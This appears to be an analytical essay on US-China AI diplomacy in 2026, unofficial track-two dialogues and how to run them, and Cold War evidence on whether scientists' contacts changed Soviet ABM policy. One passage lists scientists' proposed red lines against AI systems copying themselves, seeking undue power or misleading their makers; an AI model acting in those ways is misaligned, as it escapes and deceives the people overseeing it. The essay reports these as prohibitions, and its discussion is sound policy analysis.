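Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

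Bessent and Trump confirmed the discussions in television interviews. Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Trump told Fox News that "we want to have some guardrails", but that agreeing on them was hard while the two countries were competing.

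Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks. About four months later, on 20 September, the two countries held a session in New York that China's commerce ministry described as the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The delay is poor evidence about either side because it's hard to know which one caused it.

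In New York, Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc notes that these controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

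China did not appear to reply to the offer at first. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI and does not mention the offer. But Xi arrived in Washington on a state visit three days after the New York session, and by 26 September both governments had announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. He Lifeng may have lacked the authority to accept, or may have been leaving the announcement to Xi. In either case, it would have been a mistake to record China's answer on 21 September as a refusal.

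The two announcements are nearly identical, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The main difference is that the American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text uses "AI". According to CBS News, the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term. But the official Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), doesn't mention such an agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Either Xi agreed to the term and his officials ignored the agreement, or the White House overstated what he had said.

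Bessent's offer had also become vaguer by the time of the announcement. He had spoken of national security events, but the agreed wording has no threshold, no definition of an incident and no date for opening the channel. China accepted the idea of a channel without settling what it would have to report.

China's acceptance shows that it did not require talks on chip controls before agreeing to this much, even though it had complained in Geneva about American restrictions. But it may have received trade concessions in return. The same list includes an arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade and an extension of earlier trade deals. Because trade negotiators had handled AI, the two sides could easily have traded the AI agreement for these concessions, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

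China also had reasons to want the channel for its own sake. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argued that Beijing fears American firms will develop powerful cyber tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese networks exposed. The channel was also reciprocal. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai had called reciprocity a condition for cooperation. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks defined by Washington alone, according to AI Safety China.

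That condition may matter more for Washington's next goal, which is to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to do this, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the tests are mostly American, China may object to them for a reason that did not apply to mutual warnings.

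China did not change its position on global rules when it agreed to a dialogue with Washington. On 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether that dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI. The spokesman said China would keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

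### Shenzhen and the missing text

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, a few days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump said there the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military AI and, AsiaOne reported, described it in two ways in the same interview. The broader version was that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, which would include a drone's choice of target. The narrower one was that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. A government could comply with that by having a general approve the start of a campaign and letting AI choose every target afterward.

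The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), confirms neither version. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions, the incident channel, or the round of AI dialogue that the two governments had promised for November.

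Neither the text of the understanding nor a Chinese statement confirming it appears to be public. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

So the only source for the understanding is one American official, whose department doesn't run the armed forces. Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described. Or he may have repeated his usual line about human control, and the Americans may have heard it as a commitment about weapons. The September episode over "super intelligence" is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the sentence in writing.

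### What Shenzhen adds to the American estimate

The worked example in the previous section asked why the United States under Trump refuses AI texts. Whether Xi agreed to the understanding matters less for that question, because a senior American official publicly counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip. That is evidence of the US government's attitude even if Xi did not agree.

If Washington objected to what the texts say about AI, it would be unlikely to boast of a rule about humans and military AI, so the likelihood under that explanation is 0.1. An understanding between two leaders involves neither the UN nor a multilateral text, so it is compatible with the other two explanations. The likelihood under each of those is only 0.5, because the leaders might easily have discussed just trade.

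| | Content | UN as forum | Any added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after New Delhi | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of the Shenzhen understanding | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability after Shenzhen | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

On these numbers, the best explanation is that Washington objects to multilateral texts that add to its duties, whatever they say about AI.

The 0.1 is the weakest assumption, because Bessent's narrow version is so mild that a government could dislike the 20 principles of A Coruña and still be happy with it. Replacing 0.1 with 0.4 gives about 0.31 for content, 0.15 for the forum and 0.54 for added duties, hardly different from before. If, as suggested earlier, Washington stayed out at A Coruña because of its quarrels with Europe, the original 0.1 gives about 0.07 for content, 0.43 for the forum and 0.50 for added duties. These results still count against the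 content explanation, but the lead of the added-duties explanation mostly disappears.

Some events would overturn this reading. If the White House disowned Bessent's account, the step based on it would have to be removed, and the numbers would return to 0.36, 0.14 and 0.50. If Washington refused to put his sentence into a bilateral written statement with China, the content explanation would become plausible again, because neither the UN nor a multilateral text could explain the refusal. The test of the third explanation is still whether the United States signs a multilateral text with real duties.

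### Whether the talks mean anything

Sceptics doubt that an acceptance in these talks shows much about what either government would do. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the dialogue as a fellow at the research group GovAI, sets out their case but does not share their conclusion. They argue that China gains from drawn-out negotiations wherever it prefers the status quo, and that either government may want to talk without acting, to pad a thin list of summit results, look like a responsible power or hold off binding rules.

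During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments pledged not to steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give their companies a competitive advantage. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable. Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on its purpose, and neither government trusted the other to judge that. A pledge of "human involvement" in military decisions could fail in the same way, because each army would judge whether its own officers had been involved.

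The other precedent is relevant to the incident channel. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Better drafting would not have helped, because the line existed and China chose not to use it. The September list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but that too will depend on each side answering the other's calls.

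Kimmel accepts much of this but still favours talks about dangers that threaten both countries, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons. Kimmel thinks export controls can stay in the economic channels that already handle them, and that the two governments will never agree about censorship. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a similar argument for the incident channel. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), he says the two sides need to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities, but don't need to trust each other first.

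According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), some former American officials make the more self-interested argument that talks give Washington insight into China's AI advances and weaknesses. Beijing presumably learns about American advances and weaknesses too.

The sceptics are right that agreeing to set up a channel commits a government to little, and that a government interested only in display would have agreed as readily as a sincere one. The next steps, which Sun lists as designated contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures, would better distinguish the two. Each side could propose a draft of these and see what the other deletes.

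## Unofficial dialogues: how they are run and what they can find out

In official talks, a diplomat who asks whether a narrower text might work has come very close to making an offer. Unofficial (track two) dialogues let people raise such ideas with little risk that they will be taken as offers. China's refusal to sign at Seoul in 2024 is a good topic for one, since the published record doesn't settle whether Beijing disliked the wording or the setting. An American participant can ask a retired Chinese diplomat whether Beijing could have accepted the Seoul wording in a two-country statement, and get an answer the same day. The answer is only one person's guess, though it might be a well-informed one.

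Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes them as an informal network based at think tanks and universities.

### Kelman's workshops

Much of the method comes from Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard who ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians from the early 1970s. Kelman invited a handful of people from each side for a few days, and a small team of academics guided the discussion. He looked for people with political influence but no official post, such as party figures, former officers, journalists and scholars who advised leaders.

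The workshops, which were not meant to produce a signed agreement, followed a fixed order. Each side first described the needs and fears that any settlement would have to address, while the other side asked questions. The group then looked for solutions that addressed both sides' fears. Finally, they discussed what would stop each leadership from accepting those solutions and how to overcome it. The order matters because people who start with solutions tend to defend positions, and the organiser then learns little about the interests behind them.

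Kelman wanted the participants to change their minds and then to carry what they had learned into politics, which specialists call transfer. These aims can conflict, because an adviser who sees the prime minister every week can easily pass on an idea but can't speculate as freely as a professor, who may have nobody in politics to tell. As a compromise, Kelman picked people between these two extremes and kept bringing them back. One group met repeatedly from 1990 to 1993, and several of its Palestinian members became advisers to their official delegation once formal talks began.

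Peter Jones, a former Canadian official who teaches at the University of Ottawa, wrote one of the main handbooks, *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015). He recommends the problem-solving workshop, which is meant to get participants to analyze the causes of a dispute together rather than repeat their positions. Guest, Aird and Heide adapted his advice to AI in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They caution that Jones mostly had violent conflicts in mind, often between groups inside one country. Two governments deciding whether to sign a text on AI are in a rather different situation.

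### Setting up a dialogue

Organisers first look for former officials, retired officers and scientists who can get a meeting in a ministry but don't need its permission to discuss ideas freely. Each side usually has its own chair, who helps set the agenda and keeps the delegation in order. With only one chair, the dialogue looks like one country's project. A neutral facilitator may also help, though Jones advises facilitators to be impartial rather than neutral, which means they should treat everyone fairly but can admit to having views.

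The venue should be politically acceptable to both sides. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both Washington and Beijing. They also recommend funding from foundations that aren't known as hawks or doves on the countries involved, because participants and governments may otherwise dismiss the dialogue as advocacy.

Most organisers adopt the Chatham House rule, under which participants can use what they hear but can't reveal who said it. Organisers decide separately whether to publish participants' names. A published list lends the dialogue some credibility, but it can also expose people to accusations of dealing with an adversary. One compromise is to publish only some of the names.

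The next step is to define terms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so two delegations can agree on "AI safety" while one is thinking of models escaping human control and the other of foreign threats to its networks. Guest and colleagues recommend a glossary, partly because writing one gives experts something useful to do together.

Then the teams have to keep meeting. People who have met five times can usually tell whether a colleague means what he says or is reciting the official line. Bringing in newcomers creates more relationships across the two countries, but shallower ones.

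After each meeting, the participants brief their own governments. Their briefings are more useful if they separate what someone said from what they inferred, and note how close the speaker is to the officials who would decide. The chairs can also agree on a short common note, so that the two governments don't get incompatible accounts.

### Questions that draw out a condition for signing

"Would your government sign this?" is a poor question. A cautious participant will say no, or will say that it depends. Four other questions work better:

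1. What text could you defend at home? This makes the participant imagine a hostile minister or newspaper, and the clause that worries them usually comes up quickly.
2. Which of these packages is least bad? A participant who won't name a minimum will often rank three complete drafts, and the ranking shows what matters most.
3. Can you state the other side's case so that they accept it as theirs? The game theorist Anatol Rapoport proposed a version of this exercise in 1960. If the first attempt fails, the correction often contains the real objection.
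4. What event would change your answer? An election, an accident or a rival's signature may matter more than any redrafting.

Guest and colleagues want participants to treat a dialogue as a shared search for the truth, not as a negotiation. Presenting packages looks much like negotiating, so the organiser has to make clear that nobody is offering anything.

To see how the questions work together, suppose that two countries, Arvia and Belmar, have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents without deciding what they would report through it, much as the United States and China did in September 2026. An unofficial group of three people from each country considers three packages.

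| Package | Incidents to report | Deadline | Report names the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any that cause serious harm | 72 hours | Yes |
| B | Only those with effects in the other country | 24 hours | No |
| C | Only those already public | Next quarterly meeting | Yes |

Belmar's participants could defend B or C at home, but not A. Arvia's participants like A best, could accept B and think C is nearly worthless. B seems to be a workable compromise, but it differs from A in three ways, and the group doesn't yet know which difference matters to Belmar.

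So the organiser changes one thing at a time and asks Belmar's participants whether they would accept the result. Two of the three think they could defend A if the report left out the model's name, but none would accept B with the name added. Belmar's difficulty is evidently with naming the model, not with the range of incidents or the deadline.

Arvia's team then tries to state Belmar's case and suggests that Belmar fears embarrassment. Belmar's team rejects this. On the second attempt, Arvia's team says that naming a secret model would show a rival what Belmar's laboratories can build and which ministries use the model. Belmar's team accepts that version. This concern also explains why they didn't mind names in package C, where the incident is already public.

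Finally, the organiser asks what would change the answer. A former Belmar minister says that if one of Arvia's AI systems shut down a hospital in Belmar, her government would want the model's name within a day, and would have to offer Arvia the same in return.

Arvia's diplomats now have a hypothesis, which they can test in official talks by sending a non-paper with the naming requirement removed. They still don't know the least favorable deadline Belmar would accept. Unofficial dialogues are generally much better for learning which clause is the obstacle than for learning how far a government would compromise on it.

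Package C resembles a real proposal. In October 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings, a Washington think tank, suggested that the United States and China begin with "selective sharing" about incidents, including discussions based on public information, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Chan preferred this to negotiating detailed disclosure requirements straight away. Arvia's experts would say that they would learn little from such a channel that they couldn't read in the newspapers, but it would at least show whether the other side attends.

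### What people can discuss without giving secrets away

Belmar's worry about naming its models also applies to the dialogue. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), also written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes two kinds of leak.

One risk is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems that could do harm. It can happen even in a conversation that is entirely about safety. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it easier to control and more useful. An expert who explains to a rival how to do this well also helps the rival build more useful models.

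The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a government's rivals learn how advanced its AI is. This can happen without anyone stating a secret. If a participant mentions that a company has started testing its models for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that the models are close to posing it. A delegation that keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons may give the same impression, rightly or wrongly.

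The main safeguard Guest and Williams propose is to keep to published information and avoid the technical details of unreleased systems. That leaves plenty to talk about:

- how companies should organise risk assessments and outside audits
- whether one national regulator works better than several
- which risks need an international agreement, and what "red lines" no developer should cross
- what published research implies about safety
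- how to keep AI systems safe when they interact with one another, which does little to make any single system more powerful

They consider it riskier to discuss how developers protect their model weights (the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned). They leave out American export controls on China because they are unsure that discussing them would be productive.

These limits can keep out the most interesting evidence about AI risks, which often comes from models that nobody outside the company has seen. They matter less to someone trying to learn why a government won't sign, because that question is about what a minister could defend, and participants can usually discuss it without revealing technical secrets. Incidents are an exception, since a serious one may be serious because it revealed a new capability. An organiser can use an invented incident or an old one instead.

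Guest and colleagues also suggest avoiding discussion of military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as a contest that one side must lose. But the longest-running of the main US-China dialogues on AI has covered military uses from the beginning.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, who spoke at a Brookings event (2025). Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

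By early 2024, the two teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. These points would not have surprised either government. The published agreements of a discreet dialogue are probably its least informative part, because anything surprising would stay in the private briefings.

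The glossary is more original. At their ninth meeting, in Munich on 18 February 2024, the teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published for six terms, including "lethality", "unmanned systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". They did not try to write shared definitions.

Learning that two governments define a term differently is useful to anyone drafting a pledge. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. China's 2018 paper for UN talks described a much narrower class of weapons, which operate without human control for the whole mission and cannot be stopped. Both governments could sign a ban on "autonomous weapons" and, under the Chinese definition, give up almost nothing that an army would want. A negotiator who has compared the two definitions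 will notice this before the ban is signed.

R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, two former US officials who take part in the dialogue, described it in July 2026 in Brookings' *From Geneva*. Edelman said it rests on mutual interest, because the two governments do not trust each other on these issues. The dialogue lets people explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Hass described progress as "very jagged", because some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others achieved a lot.

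The dialogues also gave some hints of Chinese interests. Edelman heard Chinese participants, among others, worry that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. He thought it significant to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving faster than the government could. Such an admission is more informative than a statement of principle, because Chinese officials have little reason to make it in public.

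### Scientists and former officials

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao from China. The scientists first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, then in Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. Unlike the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, they publish signed statements.

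At Ditchley, participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing, they proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do any of these things. In Venice, they called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies.

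These statements are good evidence that eminent scientists in both countries share the same fears, but much weaker evidence about what their governments would sign. A computer scientist in Beijing may have no better idea than one in Montreal of what the Chinese foreign ministry would accept, and the statements don't record which versions anyone refused.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation, runs a dialogue of a third kind with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth round took place in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The members were former officials and people from universities, think tanks and industry. Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led a Chinese delegation that included the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association.

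The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates' recommendations. The delegates wanted the two governments to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also proposed official talks on AI safety, and a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts. They thought testing methods that each side could use and compare were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards.

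They also wanted both countries to support "a minimally viable global governance framework". Eight months later, a US official publicly rejected global AI governance. The American delegates had endorsed something their government would not sign, so their consensus was poor evidence of the terms Washington would accept, even if the idea was sensible.

### When participants are the wrong people, or say the wrong things

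Participants may simply repeat official lines. This risk is probably greater with participants from Chinese institutions, who Guest and colleagues expect to have closer ties to their government on average, which may limit what they can say. Organisers respond by keeping the talks confidential, choosing technical topics and forming small working groups, particularly when the main group is stuck. Meals and excursions also help. Close ties can also be useful to the listener, because when a well-connected participant departs from the official line, someone in the government may want to see how the other side reacts.

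Even a frank conversation may not reach anyone with the authority to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where expertise in AI testing and political authority are often held by different people. One answer is to include officials, though everyone then tends to speak more carefully. A track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August 2026 included representatives of Chinese government agencies and had AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

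On the American side, access also depends on elections. Kahl and Hass know how a White House works, but they served under Democratic presidents. A Republican with less experience of China may know more about what the Trump administration would accept.

The hardest problem to fix is that organisers may choose people who already agree. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people who have diverse views of the other country but are also keen to cooperate on AI safety. The second criterion will tend to undermine the first, because a hawk who thinks talking to China about AI is a mistake won't seem keen to cooperate. In a small poll by Kimmel, people involved in unofficial AI talks rated nearly every topic as more feasible for official talks than former US negotiators did.

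Kelman saw a related danger in the groups he ran. If participants grow too close to one another, they lose credibility at home, so he thought their coalition should remain uneasy. An organiser who can't recruit a hardliner can at least ask each delegation to name the official most likely to block a text and to argue that official's case. This isn't as good as having the official there, but it stops participants who agree with one another from assuming that their governments would agree too.

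### Evidence that ideas reach governments

It is hard to prove that unofficial dialogues influence official negotiations. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, credits unofficial statements, including those from Ditchley and Beijing, with having informed official negotiations. "Informed" could mean that a negotiator borrowed a clause, or only that someone had a copy of the statement. Good evidence would be an official's account of what changed because of a dialogue, or distinctive wording that appeared in an unofficial text before a government one.

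The best candidate for an idea that passed from unofficial dialogue into government policy is the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed on it by early 2024, and Biden and Xi affirmed it that November. But the United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, so the dialogue can't have given Washington the idea. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also weakens any strong claim that the policy came from the dialogue. It describes the two governments as negotiating the timing and context of the announcement, not the policy itself, which each favoured for its own reasons. At most, the unofficial talks may have helped Washington learn that Beijing could affirm the same principle.

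There is also some evidence that what is learned in unofficial talks doesn't reach official ones. In early 2024, the Brookings participants hoped that the two kinds of talks would inform each other. In May, the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva, just before a group of well-connected experts met in Thailand for what DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) called a "deeper-diving exchange". Hass now calls the Geneva talks "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. After more than four years of unofficial meetings, someone could surely have warned each government what the other wanted to discuss, but either nobody did or the officials didn't listen.

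Two of the positions taken by the October 2025 dialogue resemble later government plans, but many other people had been asking for the same things. Its members recommended official talks on AI safety, and Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue the following May. The members also favoured comparable testing methods, and by November 2026 Bessent expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing. The recommendation on cyberattacks against AI data centres is more distinctive, so a similar sentence in a US-China text would be much stronger evidence that ideas had passed from the dialogue to the governments.

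## Evidence from the Cold War that unofficial contacts changed a government's position

Outsiders can't yet read the papers that would show whether today's unofficial AI dialogues changed any official's mind, but many of the equivalent Cold War papers are open, and many participants have talked about what happened. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, five years after its premier had refused even to set a date for talks. In 1986 Soviet scientists let Americans install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site to show that outsiders could check a ban on nuclear tests, but the US government still refused the ban.

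### How process tracing works

Process tracing is a method for investigating what caused a single decision. The researcher lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left if it were true, such as a memo, a date or a quarrel between ministries, and then looks for that evidence in documents and testimony.

Suppose that Belmar, the invented country from the earlier examples, stops objecting to naming AI models in incident reports, and a professor who attended an unofficial dialogue takes the credit. The professor is wrong if Belmar's cabinet made the decision a month before the dialogue met. If the cabinet decided a month afterwards, the professor may be right, but the change could also have had other causes. A cabinet memo that repeated the dialogue's argument and cited the dialogue as its source would be much better evidence, because such a memo would be unlikely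 to exist if the dialogue had had no effect. The professor's memoirs would be worse evidence, because people like to believe they had an influence.

### What Kosygin refused at Glassboro

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down incoming missiles. By the mid-1960s, many American scientists and officials thought such systems would make the arms race worse, because a country facing one would build more missiles to get through it. *On Libya Antimissile defense* (Timerbaev, 2023), a memoir by a former Soviet diplomat, describes the Soviet leadership's view as "naively simple: defense is good, offense is evil". The Soviet Union had intercepted a ballistic missile in 1961 and was building an ABM system around Moscow.

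In June 1967, President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson asked several times when and where talks on ABM systems could begin, but never got a date. Kosygin did not flatly refuse to limit ABMs, but he wanted to discuss "the entire complex of the arms race in offensive and defensive weapons", according to an American summary by Read, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*.

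McNamara told Kosygin that the United States also wanted limits on both offensive and defensive systems. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin still complained that the American proposals covered only defensive systems, and Johnson had to correct him again. Kosygin added that he saw little hope for disarmament talks while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

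Kosygin had two conditions. The final deal met the first, because the two governments signed the ABM Treaty together with an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles. The Soviet government dropped the second, since American troops were still fighting in Vietnam when it agreed to talks in 1968 and when it signed in 1972. The reversal was therefore smaller than it looks. By June 1967 Washington was already offering roughly the package Moscow wanted, and Kosygin either didn't believe it or preferred to wait.

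### What the scientists told one another

The Pugwash conferences began bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1957. A smaller offshoot, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, first met in June 1964. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired the American side, which the Ford Foundation funded. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured Soviet cooperation.

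In 1964 the Americans argued that a determined enemy could defeat any ABM system and that building one would speed up the arms race. They proposed a treaty. Millionshchikov later recalled that the Soviet scientists had opposed the idea and hadn't even thought it worth analysing.

That recollection comes from *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' minutes of a meeting in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. By then the United States had announced a light ABM system of its own, aimed mainly at China. Aleksandr Shchukin, a Soviet radio engineer, asked whether the Americans meant that Soviet defences had led them to put several warheads on each missile. George Rathjens, an American defence analyst, said yes, this was actually happening.

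The Soviet participants raised objections. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, thought that both countries would keep improving their missiles whatever happened to defences, and Shchukin agreed with him. When the Americans suggested keeping ABM systems "thin", Shchukin replied that a system too thin to affect the balance would be a cobweb, useless against an attack.

The Soviet participants also thought that the Americans were the ones who had changed position. Several welcomed the Americans' willingness to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which they saw as new, and Millionshchikov was "very satisfied with the change". But Johnson and McNamara had already told Kosygin six months earlier that they were willing to do this. Perhaps the meeting's main contribution was to convince influential Soviet scientists that the American offer was real, a more modest achievement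 than teaching them a new theory of deterrence.

### How the argument reached Soviet leaders

Timerbaev's account provides the best record. From early 1964, American officials and others approached Soviet representatives about giving up anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems. On 16 January, William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, raised the idea over lunch with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Foster said a major system would cost $15 billion to $20 billion or more, according to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021). Other approaches reached Moscow through scholars in the Pugwash movement.

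Timerbaev's superior, Kirill Novikov, already doubted that ABM systems could work, and told him to collect these messages. By late 1965 or early 1966 there were enough to show the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Gromyko signed a note asking the party leadership to have the relevant agencies work out a position, but crossed out its three-month deadline.

Timerbaev writes that "a brouhaha then erupted". Shchukin, who chaired the scientific council of the commission overseeing the arms industry, summoned him to the Kremlin several times to ask how anyone could forbid defence. Moscow nevertheless told Dobrynin on 18 March 1966 to sound out the Americans on limiting ABM systems together with offensive weapons. Foster was unenthusiastic about the combined limits.

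This account links the scholars' messages to a policy paper, and that paper to an instruction to an ambassador. But it is one man's recollection, some forty years after the events. The file also mixed messages from scholars and American officials, so nobody can tell whether Gromyko would have acted on the officials' messages alone.

The group's access is well documented for the later meeting. Beforehand, Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara that, according to his Soviet contacts, Kosygin had cleared the idea. Doty admitted he couldn't be sure how the channel connected to decision-makers. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists Shchukin as a full participant and a general from the General Staff among the observers. The chief Soviet sceptic could thus hear the American case for himself. The Americans included Henry Kissinger, who became President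 Nixon's national security adviser just over a year later.

Even so, Millionshchikov was not ready to pass the group's questions to Soviet leaders. He said that if he recommended them to a leader, the leader would examine him like a student, and he didn't yet have the answers.

Other testimony gives the scientists more credit. Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich helped change their government's position. *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*, in Physics Today, describes a 1983 letter in which Soviet scientists recalled to their American colleagues how American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet ones that missile defences were futile. But the Soviet scientists wanted American help against President Reagan's new missile defence programme, so they had a reason to overstate the Americans' influence.

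### Cost, technical failure and the American programme

Dates are the best evidence for separating the scientists' influence from its rivals.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1964 | Foster raises ABM limits with Dobrynin |
| March 1966 | Moscow tells Dobrynin to explore a package |
| June 1967 | Kosygin sets no date for talks at Glassboro |
| September 1967 | Washington announces a light ABM system |
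| December 1967 | Scientists meet in Moscow |
| July 1968 | Both governments announce talks on offensive and defensive weapons |
| March 1969 | Nixon announces Safeguard, a revised ABM programme |
| Late 1969 | Talks begin, after a delay over the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia |
| May 1972 | The two governments sign the ABM Treaty |

The American programme can't explain the Soviet soundings of March 1966, which came eighteen months before Washington announced a system, but it may well explain later steps. Nixon planned twelve Safeguard sites, which he could use as a bargaining chip. However, Safeguard met strong opposition in Congress, backed by influential scientists, according to the National Security Archive. Moscow could have waited to see whether Congress would cancel it without a Soviet concession. Moscow signed in 1972, which suggests it either took the programme seriously or had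 other reasons to want a deal.

Kosygin was certainly concerned about cost. At Glassboro he talked about how hard it was to refuse requests for money at home. According to the *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, thought Kosygin was conscious of costs but was less sure that the military or the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, were. Yet limiting only defences would have saved money on ABM systems immediately, and Kosygin disliked that idea. McNamara's argument that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones shocked him. Cost helps explain why Moscow wanted an agreement, but not why it insisted on including offensive weapons, unless it expected to save money on those too.

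The system around Moscow also worked badly. In May 1966 a White House official wrote that a "very small number of missiles" with decoys could probably overwhelm it, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). Soviet engineers could have noticed this without the American scientists. But a government whose defences don't work can stop building them without a treaty, which it needs only to restrain the other side. Soviet officials' growing doubts about ABM systems also fit both explanations, since the American scientists had been telling them that such systems would fail. A Soviet engineering review that reached this conclusion before the American approaches would help show which explanation is right.

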